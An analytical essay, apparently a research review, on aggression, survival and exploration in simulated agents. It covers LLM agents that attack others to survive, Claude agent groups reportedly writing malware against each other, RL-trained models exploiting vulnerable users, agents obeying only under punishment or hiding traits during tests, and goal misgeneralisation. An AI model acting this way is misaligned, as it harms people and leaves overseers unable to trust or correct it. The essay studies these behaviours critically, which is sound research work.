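The treasure task tests whether agents will risk their survival for an assigned goal. Each agent receives instructions to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In the dangerous version, the instructions add that the agent must cross poison, and that stepping on it will soon kill the agent. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models went for the treasure every time, and GPT-4o-mini did so half the time. With poison in the way, four models went for the treasure in only a third of trials. GPT-4o agents often stopped at the edge or turned back.

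An agent could refuse to cross for the sake of the task. Crossing achieves nothing if poison kills the agent before it reaches the treasure, and the warning doesn't make clear how long "soon" is. Omohundro's chess-playing robot would hesitate for the same reason.

Attacking others and refusing to cross the poison seem to be separate responses to separate situations, rather than effects of a single survival instinct. If one instinct lay behind both, the models that killed to stay alive should also have refused to cross. GPT-4o fits this pattern, but Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials and always crossed, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, gave its energy away in five out of six trials, and usually refused to cross. There were too few trials to rank the models reliably, but a difference as large as that between never and always is harder to dismiss.

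Masumori and Ikegami count all of this varied behaviour as survival-oriented. In their account, some models protect themselves, others put the group first, and others concentrate on offspring. If attacking a neighbour and feeding it both count as evidence of a survival instinct, almost any sensible action probably would too.

### A bias that barely showed

*Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies* (Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment in a similar world, with 135 runs of up to 200 steps, each starting with 50 agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, which had never attacked in the two-agent test. Each agent had a "gene", a number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherited with a small change, much like the heritable markers in Turchin and Burtsev's model. The prompt stated explicitly that the more two agents' genes differed, the more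 aggressive they would be toward each other.

The instruction had very little effect. Agents that attacked differed from their adjacent neighbours by 0.645 on average, compared with 0.606 for agents that did something else. The correlation between this difference and attacking was 0.024, so the difference explained less than 0.1% of the variance in attacking. Turchin and Burtsev's agents evolved such a bias through selection, without any instruction, but nothing in the newer simulation favoured agents that followed the instruction, at least not over so few generations.

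Wealth seemed to matter more. The agent with more sugar nearly always wins a fight, and the winner kills the loser and takes everything it had. Agents learn from the prompt what the winner gets but not what decides the fight, and they can't see how much their neighbours have. Even so, agents with over 100 units more than a neighbour attacked it on about 2.6% of opportunities, compared with 0.8% for those with slightly less than their neighbour and 1.5% for those with over 100 units less. Moroni and colleagues conclude that the agents behave as if they were estimating their rivals' strength, and that the very poor attack out of desperation.

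At least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Agents know how much sugar they themselves have. An agent with 150 units is richer than most of its neighbours, so if it attacks because it feels secure, it will usually attack a poorer agent without estimating that agent's sugar. Similarly, an agent that attacks when it is nearly starving will usually attack a richer one.

The evidence that reasoning affected attacks strongly and the kin instruction only weakly is also less clear than it looks. To measure rationality, the researchers worked out when an all-knowing agent would gain more by attacking than by foraging. The actual agents attacked on 1.41% of those occasions and on 1.03% of the others. Dividing the reported test statistic (116.5) by the number of opportunities (376,419) gives the share of variance that rationality explains, about 0.03%. The kin instruction explains about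 0.06%. Attacks are so rare that almost any factor would explain very little of the variance, so attack rates are a better guide. Among agents that could see six or more others, the attack rate was 6.0% when those others were genetically similar and 12.3% when they were very different, although the second figure is based on only 219 observations.

The probabilities attached to these results also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the 30 opportunities that arise when two agents stand side by side for 30 steps are not independent.

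Attacks in the study rose with scarcity, from 2–3% of decisions on the richest maps to about 4–5% on the poorest. This agrees with Gathering, and it comes from agents that had never practised in the world. It also shows that GPT-4o-mini's result of zero in the two-agent test meant little, although the later prompt did mention aggression.

### Agents told to survive

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a useful contrast because it wrote aggression into the agents' prompts rather than leaving it to emerge. It gave nine agents run by GPT-3.5 Turbo some land and two days' food. Each day an agent could farm, trade, rob or donate. The prompt described the agent as self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, and required it to rob others if it had less than 1 unit of food.

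Across 85 runs, robbery made up 39% of the agents' actions in the early period, and no agent ever donated anything. An agent that gave in to a robber became its permanent subordinate and could expect protection in return. Eventually every agent answered to a single ruler, directly or through others, and robbery fell to under 4% of actions.

The early robberies show that the model follows instructions, and Dai and colleagues interpret the absence of donations in the same way. The later decline in robberies is more informative, though the rules contributed to it, since the prompt told agents that robbing a subordinate would bring them no more fame. Agents also responded to what happened to them. They robbed again sooner after a victim gave in than after one fought back. They took over 90 days on average to settle on a ruler when they had only one day's memory, compared with 21 days in one run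 with the usual memory.

Each agent's prompt also contained a number for its aggressiveness, which was only weakly related to what the agent did. As in the study with genes, a number meant to set the agent's temperament had little effect on its behavior, while a plain statement of its circumstances had a large effect. The description of an agent's situation may therefore be a better guide to what it is disposed to do than the description of its character, at least when the character is given only as a number.

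### Habit, reasoning or role-play

A language model may attack other agents even though it was never trained in the simulated world. Masumori and Ikegami think the tendency comes from human text. People's writing about decisions and resources is full of ways of thinking that helped their ancestors survive, and a model may adopt them by learning to predict that writing. The model may instead reason from the rules in the prompt that it should attack, as Omohundro's robot would. Or it may be playing a character, since a prompt about dwindling energy, death and a nearby victim resembles the opening of a survival story, and the model continues the story.

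The three explanations overlap, because a model learns both to reason and to tell stories from text, but they predict different behavior. Behavior that comes from reasoning should change when the payoffs change, but not when only the wording does. Behavior that comes from role-play should change with the story. An absorbed habit of self-preservation should appear across many stories, including some where it gains the agent nothing. Of the three, this habit is the closest to a drive.

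The sentence about a game changed no payoff, so if its effect on GPT-4o is real, it counts against pure reasoning as the explanation for the attacks. It also counts against a robust habit, because a habit that disappears when the prompt mentions a game depends heavily on cues. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop in attacks as a sign that the aggression was genuine when the threat seemed genuine. Their interpretation requires GPT-4o to have believed the original prompt, which describes a world made of coordinates. Role-play explains the drop at least as well, because GPT-4o could have played a desperate survivor under the original prompt and a polite board-game player under the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often with both prompts, so its attacks may have a different explanation.

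The human-text explanation does not easily account for the differences between models. All eight learned from human writing, presumably with much overlap, yet their attack rates ranged from 0% to 83%. Human text could explain why attacking comes up as an option in all of them, but not why only some attack. The further training each company gives its models is the obvious candidate for explaining that difference. None of the experiments varied the training text, so the human-text explanation remains a conjecture.

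Games with clearer incentives provide better evidence of reasoning. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games between agents run by four models. War broke out in 65% of games in the basic version and in 81.3% when there were more players. When the agents were told that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Game theorists expect this, because nobody has a reason to keep the peace in the last round, and therefore nobody has one in the round before. All four models shifted in the same direction from very different starting levels, and GPT-5 was the most warlike. Their training data surely included writing about such games, so they may have recalled the textbook result instead of working it out, but they responded to the incentives in either case.

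Incentives can also discourage conflict. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents sharing a network or competing in a market tended to cooperate, contrary to the standard equilibrium prediction, when the prompt described many rounds and a situation in which both sides could gain. The researchers caution that the results depend on the prompt and the model.

Claude Sonnet 4 provides the most striking evidence for role-play. It never attacked its starving neighbour, but Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that it, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash all used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every simulation when researchers cast them as the leaders of rival powers in a nuclear crisis. The two situations differ in far more than the role, including the stakes and the available options. Still, a model's restraint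 in one story is clearly a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

The agents' own explanations can't establish why they attack. GPT-4o's stated reasons sound like reasoning about survival, but a model playing a survivor would give the same reasons. *MemeEconomy* (2026) measured how far models acknowledged what they were doing when they made ethically questionable choices. For Mistral Large, the measure fell from about 55% in normal conditions to 31% under economic desperation and 18% in competition with other agents. Stated motives may therefore be least informative under desperation and competition, where researchers most want to know the real ones.

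Modifying the two-agent test could separate the explanations. Since the world contains no food, the only benefit of killing a neighbour is its energy. Experimenters could tell both agents that there is no food and that a dead agent's energy is lost. A reasoning agent should then stop attacking, but one with a robust habit might continue. If experimenters also replaced "energy", "die" and "kill" with invented words while keeping the rules the same, an agent that was only continuing a familiar story should no longer be able to follow it. The test needs few enough resources to run a hundred times per condition instead of six.

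### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent test with the models of 2026. The closest experiment is a set of simulated societies, described by Fortune (2026), that ran for 15 days under economic pressure and scarcity. The society run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its whole population alive and approved 98% of its proposals. The one run by Gemini 3 Flash recorded 683 crimes, and the one run by Grok 4.1 Fast was also very disorderly. The entertainment site Pajiba notes that all the societies had the same rules and tools. Each agent had a goal that came with its job, such as engineer or mediator. Each model had only one society, so the results don't show how much a second run would differ.

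*Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), which varied the supply of resources, also found large differences between models. Some hardly ever broke the ethical rules, while others broke them up to 36 times in one simulation, even when resources were abundant. Scarcity can raise aggression, as it did in Gathering, but some language models are apparently aggressive without it.

A test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had no survival theme. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), a report from Thailand's computer emergency response team, describes three groups of Claude agents on one virtual machine, each told to rewrite the same Python system in a different programming language. The groups came into conflict over the shared workspace and began to attack each other. The agents could not all achieve their assigned goals in the same place, and attacking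 a rival group served those goals, which is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom describe. Reasoning from the situation explains this case better than it explains behaviour in a story about hunger, although the details of the prompts could change that judgement.

Even a clear case of aggression in a language model would not cleanly test Zador and LeCun's claim, because the people who wrote its training text had ancestors that fought for food, even though the model did not. If Masumori and Ikegami are right about where the behaviour comes from, natural selection shaped it indirectly, through that text. The agents in Gathering learned to remove their rivals without any human text or prior training, so they are better evidence that aggression can arise without a history of selection.

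## Raising and lowering aggression and exploration by design

If foragers fight only when food is scarce, a designer can stop the fights by adding food. This doesn't change the foragers themselves, so they will fight again in the next shortage. To change the foragers, the designer has to alter what selection favours over many generations, or what learners find rewarding. Adding food and changing the foragers can look equally successful until food is scarce again.

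### More dangerous fights

*The degree of potential damage in agonistic contests* (Lowe, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2005) varied how badly evolving agents could hurt each other while competing for indivisible resources. Aggressive encounters became more frequent when agents could do little damage, as the hawk-dove formula $V/C$ predicts. Bejjani and colleagues found the opposite when they weakened attacks, probably because attackers in their simulation get food only if the victim dies.

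Making fights dangerous may produce a population in which few agents attack at all. But if agents can sense how much harm an opponent could do, selection may instead favour attacking only harmless opponents, and aggression would return as soon as weapons became less harmful. An experimenter could distinguish these outcomes by moving agents from a dangerous world to a safe one and counting their attacks before they reproduce.

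Lowe and colleagues also let their agents evolve ritualised displays, which can settle a contest without a fight. Displays tended to reduce aggressive approaches and deaths when the potential damage was high or low, but aggression and deaths rose when it was intermediate.

A display can settle a contest only if it helps show who would win. In *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble simulated two agents of varying fighting ability that competed for a resource and could see each other's movements as they happened. Reliable communication of fighting ability did not evolve. Weak agents have a reason to look strong, and if enough of them do, their opponents have no reason to back down. A designer could avoid this problem by making each agent's strength visible. That would spare the weaker agent a hopeless fight, but evenly matched agents would be as ready to fight as before.

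### Smaller prizes and turn-taking

Franz, van der Post and colleagues found in *The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (2011) that the size of the prize can affect how agents treat each other over repeated meetings. In their model, agents live in groups of ten, and each pair meets ten times over a resource that only one can have. Each agent has a separate probability $w$ of being willing to fight each other member of its group, and $w$ starts at 1. If only one agent is willing to fight, it takes the resource. If neither is, one of them gets it at random. If both are, they fight, which harms both.

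After each contest, an inherited number $U$, between −1 and 1, changes the agent's willingness to fight that opponent again:

| | If $U$ is positive | If $U$ is negative |
|---|---|---|
| After winning | $w + U(1-w)$ | $w + Uw$ |
| After losing | $w - Uw$ | $w - U(1-w)$ |

When both agents have $U = 1$, they fight once. The winner is then always ready to fight and the loser never is, so the winner takes all ten prizes. When both have $U = -1$, they also fight once, but the winner backs down next time and the loser doesn't. They take turns from then on and get five prizes each, a difference that a count of fights would miss.

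Franz and colleagues ran the model for 5,000 generations with prizes worth 1 to 10 units of fitness. One round of fighting took 1 unit from each of two evenly matched opponents. Stable dominance could evolve at every prize value, but turn-taking evolved only when the prize was worth 4 units or less.

This happens because agents also inherit a threshold for giving up a fight. Agents that establish dominance benefit from finding out who is stronger, so when the prize is larger, it is worth fighting longer to make sure. Turn-takers fight only to decide who goes first, so they give up quickly whatever the prize. As prizes grow, turn-takers lose more often to opponents that fight on.

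When prizes are small, dominance and turn-taking both resist invasion once they are common, so a designer who divides food into smaller portions might also have to start with a population made up mostly of turn-takers. Turn-taking evolved over a wider range of prizes when agents' estimates of strength were less accurate. Making strength visible might prevent some fights between unequal opponents, but it could also lead to a society in which the strong take everything.

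Turn-taking can prevent fights without removing the agents' readiness to fight. A turn-taker that has just lost is always willing to fight next time, and only its opponent's retreat prevents a fight. Under the rules in the table, if an opponent with $U = 1$ wins the first fight, both agents are willing to fight again, and they do so at every meeting until the turn-taker wins.

### Guilt and envy

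A designer can change the goals of reinforcement learners by adding a term to their reward. In 2018, DeepMind researchers tried this in two five-player games in which players collect apples worth 1 point each. In Harvest, as in the orchard of Perolat and colleagues, a patch of apples never regrows once players strip it bare. In Cleanup, apples stop growing if waste builds up in a distant water supply. Cleaning the water earns no points, so each player does better by staying near the apples while the others clean. Players in both games can fine each other with a beam.

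Ordinary learners did badly at both games. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, therefore gave some players a dislike of inequality, using a formula from behavioural economics. If player $i$ earns $r_i$ and there are $N$ players, its reward becomes

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

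The $\alpha$ term penalises being behind others, and the $\beta$ term being ahead. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt. Because players pick apples at different times, the researchers compared running totals in which older apples gradually count for less.

Guilt worked best in Cleanup, provided that enough players had it, and it worked without fines. The researchers got their strongest results with $\beta$ at 0.05 and $\alpha$ at 5. Even with such a small $\beta$, the penalty adds up because an apple stays in the running total for many steps. If the total fades by 2.5% per step, a player who is ahead of everyone and picks one more apple eventually loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 points (ignoring discounting), twice what the apple was worth. Such a player does better to stop picking until the others catch up, and may as well clean in the meantime.

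Envy didn't help in Cleanup but worked well in Harvest, even when only one of the five players was envious. That player fined the others for picking too much, and the fines came quickly enough for the others to connect them with the picking. The damage to the orchard comes much later, so it is hard to learn from.

Fining counts as aggression here because it harms another player. With five players and $\alpha$ at 5, an envious player immediately gains the equivalent of 1.25 points for each point a richer rival loses. This holds even if the rival got rich without damaging the orchard, so the designer has reduced greed by adding something close to a drive to harm whoever is ahead. The other four players have the same goals as before. They pick less because picking now brings fines, and they would presumably go back to stripping the orchard if the envious player left.

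### Selecting for the group

Hughes and colleagues set the strengths of guilt and envy by trying different values. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used evolution to find the inner rewards in the same two games. A small neural network computes each player's inner reward from all five players' recent earnings. The players learn to increase their total reward, while selection and mutation change the weights of the reward networks over a longer period.

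The researchers compared several ways of choosing which reward networks to copy and who plays with whom. In some runs, they grouped players by how cooperative each had recently been. In others, all five players in a game shared one reward network, and the program scored that network by the group's total earnings.

| Inner reward | Players in each game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Random | 0 in Cleanup, 400 in Harvest |
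| None | Similarly cooperative | The same |
| Separate for each player | Random | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Separate for each player | Similarly cooperative | Very high |
| Shared by all five | Random | About as high as with similarly cooperative players |

The shared networks also did as well as the hand-made dislike of inequality.

A small example shows why the unit of selection matters. Suppose a player who cleans misses 2 apples but provides 1 extra apple for each of the five players, itself included. The cleaner is 1 apple worse off, while the group as a whole gains 3. If groups form at random, cleaners and idlers have equally helpful companions on average, so idlers collect 1 apple more than cleaners and leave more copies. A taste for cleaning then dies out, even though every group would benefit from it.

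When all five players share a reward network, nobody with a taste for cleaning plays alongside idlers. A group of cleaners collects 5 − 2 = 3 apples per player more than a group of idlers, so selection favours the taste. Grouping similar players has much the same effect. If a cleaner has on average $k_c$ other cleaners among its four companions and an idler has $k_i$, cleaning is favoured when

$$k_c - k_i > 1.$$

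With random groups the difference is zero, and with perfect sorting it is 4.

Wang and colleagues introduced sharing and the group score together, so their results don't show which was responsible. In this example, sharing alone would be enough. When everyone in a game has the same reward network, the average player's earnings are always a fifth of the group's total, so both scores rank the networks in the same order.

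Maynard Smith and Price thought selection between groups was too weak to explain restraint in animals. A designer doesn't face this limit because they can choose what the program copies.

Sharing reward networks also affected aggression in Harvest, where players with separate networks fined each other more than players with the most successful shared networks. In this version of the game, a fine takes 50 points from its target and 1 from the player who imposes it, so frequent fining can easily wipe out the gains from a better harvest.

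The evolved rewards differed between the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for players to be rewarded when other players were. In Harvest, the network evolved two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because players also had to discourage each other from picking too much. A designer who wrote one general rule for cooperation might have missed this difference.

This method changes players' dispositions more than making fights dangerous or prizes small does, because players come to value something other than their own apples. But it depends on the designer keeping control of who gets copied. If generous players had to mix with selfish ones and the program copied whoever earned most, the generous players would be at the same disadvantage as the cleaners. Wang and colleagues also assumed that players know exactly what the others have earned. For future work, they suggest making this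 information incomplete or noisy, or allowing deception.

### Moods that evolve under punishment

Wang and colleagues got little cooperation when they selected individuals, but a newer simulation suggests that individual selection can produce restraint if agents punish each other. In *Normative Feeling* (2025), Anagnou, Polani and Salge started with 100 agents sharing one food supply. The supply averaged 10 units per step but varied between 0 and 20. Each agent used 0.1 units per step, so the average supply was just enough for all 100. Agents died when they ran out of energy and reproduced when they had more than 10 units.

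Each agent has a mood, a single number that rises or falls with events such as going hungry, gaining energy or seeing others punished. The mood changes how much the agent tries to eat. Evolution determines which events affect the mood, whether each raises or lowers it, and how the mood changes appetite.

Agents that could only compete for food evolved to eat more when they were hungry or losing energy. The population grew while food was plentiful, used up the supply, and collapsed.

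In other runs, each agent could also punish any of the ten agents before it that had eaten more than it would tolerate. A punishment takes 0.6 units of energy from the target, as much as six steps of ordinary living, and 0.06 from the punisher. An agent punished by all ten of its observers loses 6 units in one step. Here agents evolved the opposite response and ate less when they were losing energy. A loss of energy often meant that others were punishing the agent for eating too much, though eating less would be a mistake for an agent that was simply short of food. Agents also ate less after seeing others punished.

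Because this evidence came from correlations between evolved weights, Anagnou and colleagues checked it by artificially raising every agent's mood for 200 steps at a time. On average, the agents then ate more and punished more, though some populations responded differently.

Only some of the runs with punishment avoided the cycle of growth and collapse, and their populations stayed very small because the agents lost so much energy to punishment. As with the envious players in Harvest, an increase in another kind of aggression reduced greed.

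The restraint was also conditional, since the same agents ate more whenever they were gaining energy. If a designer switched punishment off, agents already alive would keep their inherited response and might starve in a shortage because they still held back, but their descendants could evolve to lose that response. Anagnou and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually control each other with signals that lower mood, which would do less damage than punishment. They haven't simulated this, and they note that it could fail if some agents "unevolve" their response to the signals, or if others use the signals to make their neighbours eat less and then take the food themselves.

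### Rewards for going somewhere new

Exploration is easier to raise because a designer can reward it directly. The difficulty is deciding what should count as new, and for how long. Many methods from the 2010s reward a learner for reaching situations that have been rare throughout its training, so the reward for a place keeps falling and never recovers. Suppose a learner spends many games exploring a hallway with a locked door at the end, and only later finds the key elsewhere. By then the hallway is no longer new, so the learner has little reason to go back and try the door.

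Stanton and Clune (2018), in *Deep Curiosity Search*, made every place new again at the start of each game. They divided the screens of Atari video games into square tiles and gave the learner a bonus $I$ of 1 the first time it touched a tile in that game. The learner's total reward was

$$\hat{R} = \beta R + (1-\beta) I,$$

where $R$ is the reward from the game itself. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they set $\beta$ to 0.25, which made a new tile worth three times as much as a full unit of game reward.

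In that game, a player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and find keys before scoring anything. The same learning algorithm without the bonus found the first key in only a handful of games. With the bonus, it reached a median of 3,500 points over 25 runs, compared with a human average of 4,367. The bonus also nearly doubled the median score in *Seaquest*, where exploring is easy. But it didn't help in *Venture*, where the median was 12 points, while a method that tracked novelty throughout training had reached 1,356.

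This bonus also rewards a learner for exploring every dead end in a maze, as Stanton and Clune admit. Such a learner resembles the earlier forager that inherited a reward for looking at unseen patches.

Another common method rewards surprise. A neural network predicts what the learner will observe next, and the learner's bonus is the size of the network's error,

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert F(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\rVert,$$

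where $s_t$ is the current situation, $a_t$ the action, $\phi$ a summary of a situation, $F$ the prediction, and $\eta$ the strength of the bonus. The error shrinks as the network gets used to a place, so the learner has to go elsewhere to find more.

Rewarding prediction error fails when something can't be predicted. If a screen shows 0 or 1 at random at every step, the network can do no better than predict 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 every time, however long it trains. A familiar corridor gives an error close to zero, so a learner rewarded for surprise will stay in front of the screen and stop exploring. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Stanton and Clune's tiles avoid it because they record only where the learner has been, but a person has to decide in advance that location is what matters. Rewarding improvement in the predictions would also avoid it, because predictions of the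 screen never improve. Gershman's proposal works similarly, since the agent loses interest in a goal once it can correctly judge its chances of reaching it.

Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search*, used prediction error to decide which policies to breed from. They summed the errors over each policy's full run in a maze or robot-control task, combined the total with the ordinary score, and moved the next generation toward the policies with the highest combined scores. This method found a greater variety of policies than other evolutionary methods, and more of them reached the reward.

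As in hide-and-seek, a search for new behaviour needn't produce curious agents. A policy that always turns left at the third corner scores well if no earlier policy did so, and it will keep turning left even when that is no longer new. A designer who wants agents to seek out new things in unfamiliar worlds would have to reward the agents themselves for doing so.

The opposite goal, an agent that no longer explores for its own sake, seems easier to reach. Stanton and Clune suggest gradually reducing the weight on the bonus near the end of training. They also suggest recording the exploring agent's experience and training a second agent on it, with only the game score as the reward. The second agent would benefit from the exploration without ever being rewarded for it, while an agent whose bonus was gradually reduced might keep habits it formed earlier in training.

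### Rewarding obedience

In *Multi-agent safety*, Ngo proposes trying to change agents' motives before they become fixed. Humans, or characters representing them, would give agents instructions inside the simulated world, with large rewards for obeying and large penalties for disobeying. Many instructions should conflict with what the agents already want. For example, rewarding a hoarder only for obeying orders to collect food would reinforce hoarding as much as obedience, so some orders should be to give food away. Ngo thinks it may even help to include orders that people would never want an agent to follow in reality, so that agents put following instructions above everything else.

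An automatic test of obedience might reward the wrong behaviour. One reader of the proposal imagined a program that tells agents to jump and scores how long they stay off the ground, which would produce agents that leap off cliffs. Agents might also exploit each other's obedience by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Selection would then favour agents that ignore any instruction not in exactly the usual form, and these agents might ignore real people too.

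A deeper objection is that agents might obey only to survive. Selection could favour agents that want to live and know that disobedience is fatal, and once outside the simulation they would have no reason to fear disobeying. Another reader used Ngo's argument about the chief executive to criticise his proposal, arguing that if agents already want to survive and gather resources when they start to receive instructions, they need only work out that obeying helps them do so.

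Ngo agreed that this is a concern but gave two reasons for hope. Training for obedience would start perhaps a fifth of the way through instead of at the very end, so the old motives would be less entrenched. Instructions can also directly counter those motives, which is much harder to arrange in the job of a chief executive.

I think the second reason is a better argument against hoarding as the motive for obedience than against survival. An agent that gives away its food on command is probably not obeying to get food. But if the program deletes disobedient agents, giving away food is still the best way to stay alive. To separate obedience from survival, some orders would have to be fatal, with the reward arriving before the agent dies. In an evolving population, the program would also have to copy the agents that obeyed such orders, since they would leave no offspring on their own.

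During training, an agent that obeys only to avoid punishment can behave exactly like one that values obedience for its own sake. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units by disobeying and lose 50 if caught. It obeys whenever the chance of being caught is above 20%, and during training that chance is close to 100%. Selection against a trait has sometimes produced agents that hide the trait during the selection test.

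A designer could make punishment visibly impossible in part of the simulated world and see whether agents still obey there. The result would be informative only if the agents believed they could not be punished. GPT-4o seemed to attack less when its prompt mentioned a game, and an agent that can tell a test from real use might obey in one but not the other.

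## From simulated populations to the goals of trained AI systems

The gap between behaviour and motive that makes obedience hard to test also affects a broader argument, which runs from foragers on a grid to the AI systems that companies train and sell:

1. An environment selects behaviour, so agents come to do what pays there.
2. The selected behaviour reflects goals that the agents have acquired.
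3. Agents carry those goals into new settings.
4. The training of present AI systems resembles such an environment.

If all of this is true, an AI system trained under competition should end up with lasting goals suited to competition, perhaps including a readiness to harm rivals.

### What selection has to work with

The simulations most strongly support the claim that environments select behaviour. Evolving foragers attacked less when attacks did less damage, and the learners in Gathering fired more when apples grew back slowly. But an environment can only select among things agents already do at least occasionally, and this limit matters a great deal in language models.

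In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 language models to satisfy simulated users. Half the users approved of advice that would harm them, such as encouragement to take up smoking. For each message, the model wrote five answers, a second model estimated how satisfied the user would be with each, and the learning algorithm made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

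In one environment, the model plays a life coach, and its prompt states which clients are insecure and easily persuaded. Larger models learned to exploit these clients less than smaller ones did (the rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84). In another environment, the model is a general-purpose chatbot that must infer from a message's style whether the user wants approval. Here, larger models learned to exploit users more (the correlation was 0.81). Both environments reward user satisfaction, so the reward alone didn't determine what the models learned. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as the model's assigned role and how openly the prompt identified vulnerable users.

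Safe answers could score about as well as harmful ones in the coaching environment. If a model seldom wrote harmful answers, the algorithm had few to reinforce, and the model could still improve by making its safe answers more appealing. The experiment used fairly small models (at most 14 billion weights) and no human users, but its result fits what happened to Turchin and Burtsev's agents, which never evolved to hunt in packs because they had no action for travelling together.

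### One behaviour, many goals

Suppose that in a training world every item of food has a rival standing on it, and a forager eats the food as soon as it drives the rival off. Driving a rival off takes effort worth 0.2. The forager values driving off a rival at $w$ and eating at $1-w$, so each encounter is worth

$$w + (1-w) - 0.2 = 0.8$$

whatever $w$ is. Foragers that care only about food, only about beating rivals, or about any mixture of the two will all attack every time. The table shows what each would do if food and rivals came apart.

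| Value of driving off a rival ($w$) | Rival on food | Rival on bare ground | Food with no rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Attacks (0.8) | Leaves it alone (−0.2) | Eats (1) |
| 0.1 | Attacks (0.8) | Leaves it alone (−0.1) | Eats (0.9) |
| 0.5 | Attacks (0.8) | Attacks (0.3) | Eats (0.5) |
| 1 | Attacks (0.8) | Attacks (0.8) | Has no reason to eat (0) |

Nothing that happens in the training world depends on $w$, so even a complete record of that world couldn't reveal $w$, and selection couldn't favour one value of it over another. In an evolving population, $w$ would drift by chance, and two populations with identical histories of fighting might behave quite differently in a new world. A forager with no goal, only a reflex to strike whatever is in front of it, would leave the same record.

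Researchers meet this problem when they try to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because a change such as doubling every reward alters no choice in any situation. The ambiguity in $w$ matters because different values lead to different actions as soon as the situation changes. More observations of the same world would not narrow down $w$, but a single encounter on bare ground would rule out many values.

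The ambiguity also explains why people can disagree so widely about what current training produces. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* points out that several rival hypotheses about AI motives have the same justification, which is that the motives could lead to behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. This is true of an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and also of a mere collection of habits tied to particular contexts. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AI systems that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI system might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

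### The coin at the end of the level

Early evidence on whether goals carry over to new settings comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the right-hand end.

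The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

The agents might instead have been heading for the wall or simply moving right. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through.

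The learning algorithm also trains a second component, which estimates how much reward will follow from each situation. Its estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. The component that chooses actions had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, so it is hard to say whether the agent's goal was to go right or to reach the wall.

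Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. This supports the view that the environment shapes what agents pursue, and it shows that a small change to the environment can have a large effect. Predicting the agents' behaviour from the reward function would have failed in the original version. A researcher could also have misjudged agents trained with the few randomised levels by studying a simulation that left those levels out.

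Another game, Keys and Chests, bears more directly on drives. An agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. The researchers reversed the ratio in the test levels. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of a level trying to collect the pictures that displayed the keys it was already carrying.

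This is close to Ngo's prediction that whatever helps reliably in training can become a motive in its own right. The agents took new routes to keys in unfamiliar mazes, so they weren't just repeating a sequence of movements. But they had stopped learning by then, so their persistence is weaker evidence of a drive than it would be if they could still have learned that extra keys were worthless.

A forager that fails in a new world may have lost its skills, or it may be heading competently for the wrong place. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these cases in a small grid world by calculating whether an agent's path was better explained by a policy seeking a particular square or by an arbitrary policy. The probability that the path came from a goal-seeking policy was over 99.9% for a path to the goal's former location, compared with about 7% for a path that got stuck. The calculation requires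 assumptions about which goals and policies are likely beforehand, and it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Later research has looked for training methods that prevent the problem. If one level in 10,000 has its coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, an agent that always runs right and misses that coin loses only 0.001 points per level on average. Ordinary training therefore hardly corrects it. On the unusual level, however, its *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is the full 10 points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that training to minimise the largest expected regret rules out goal misgeneralisation in theory. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

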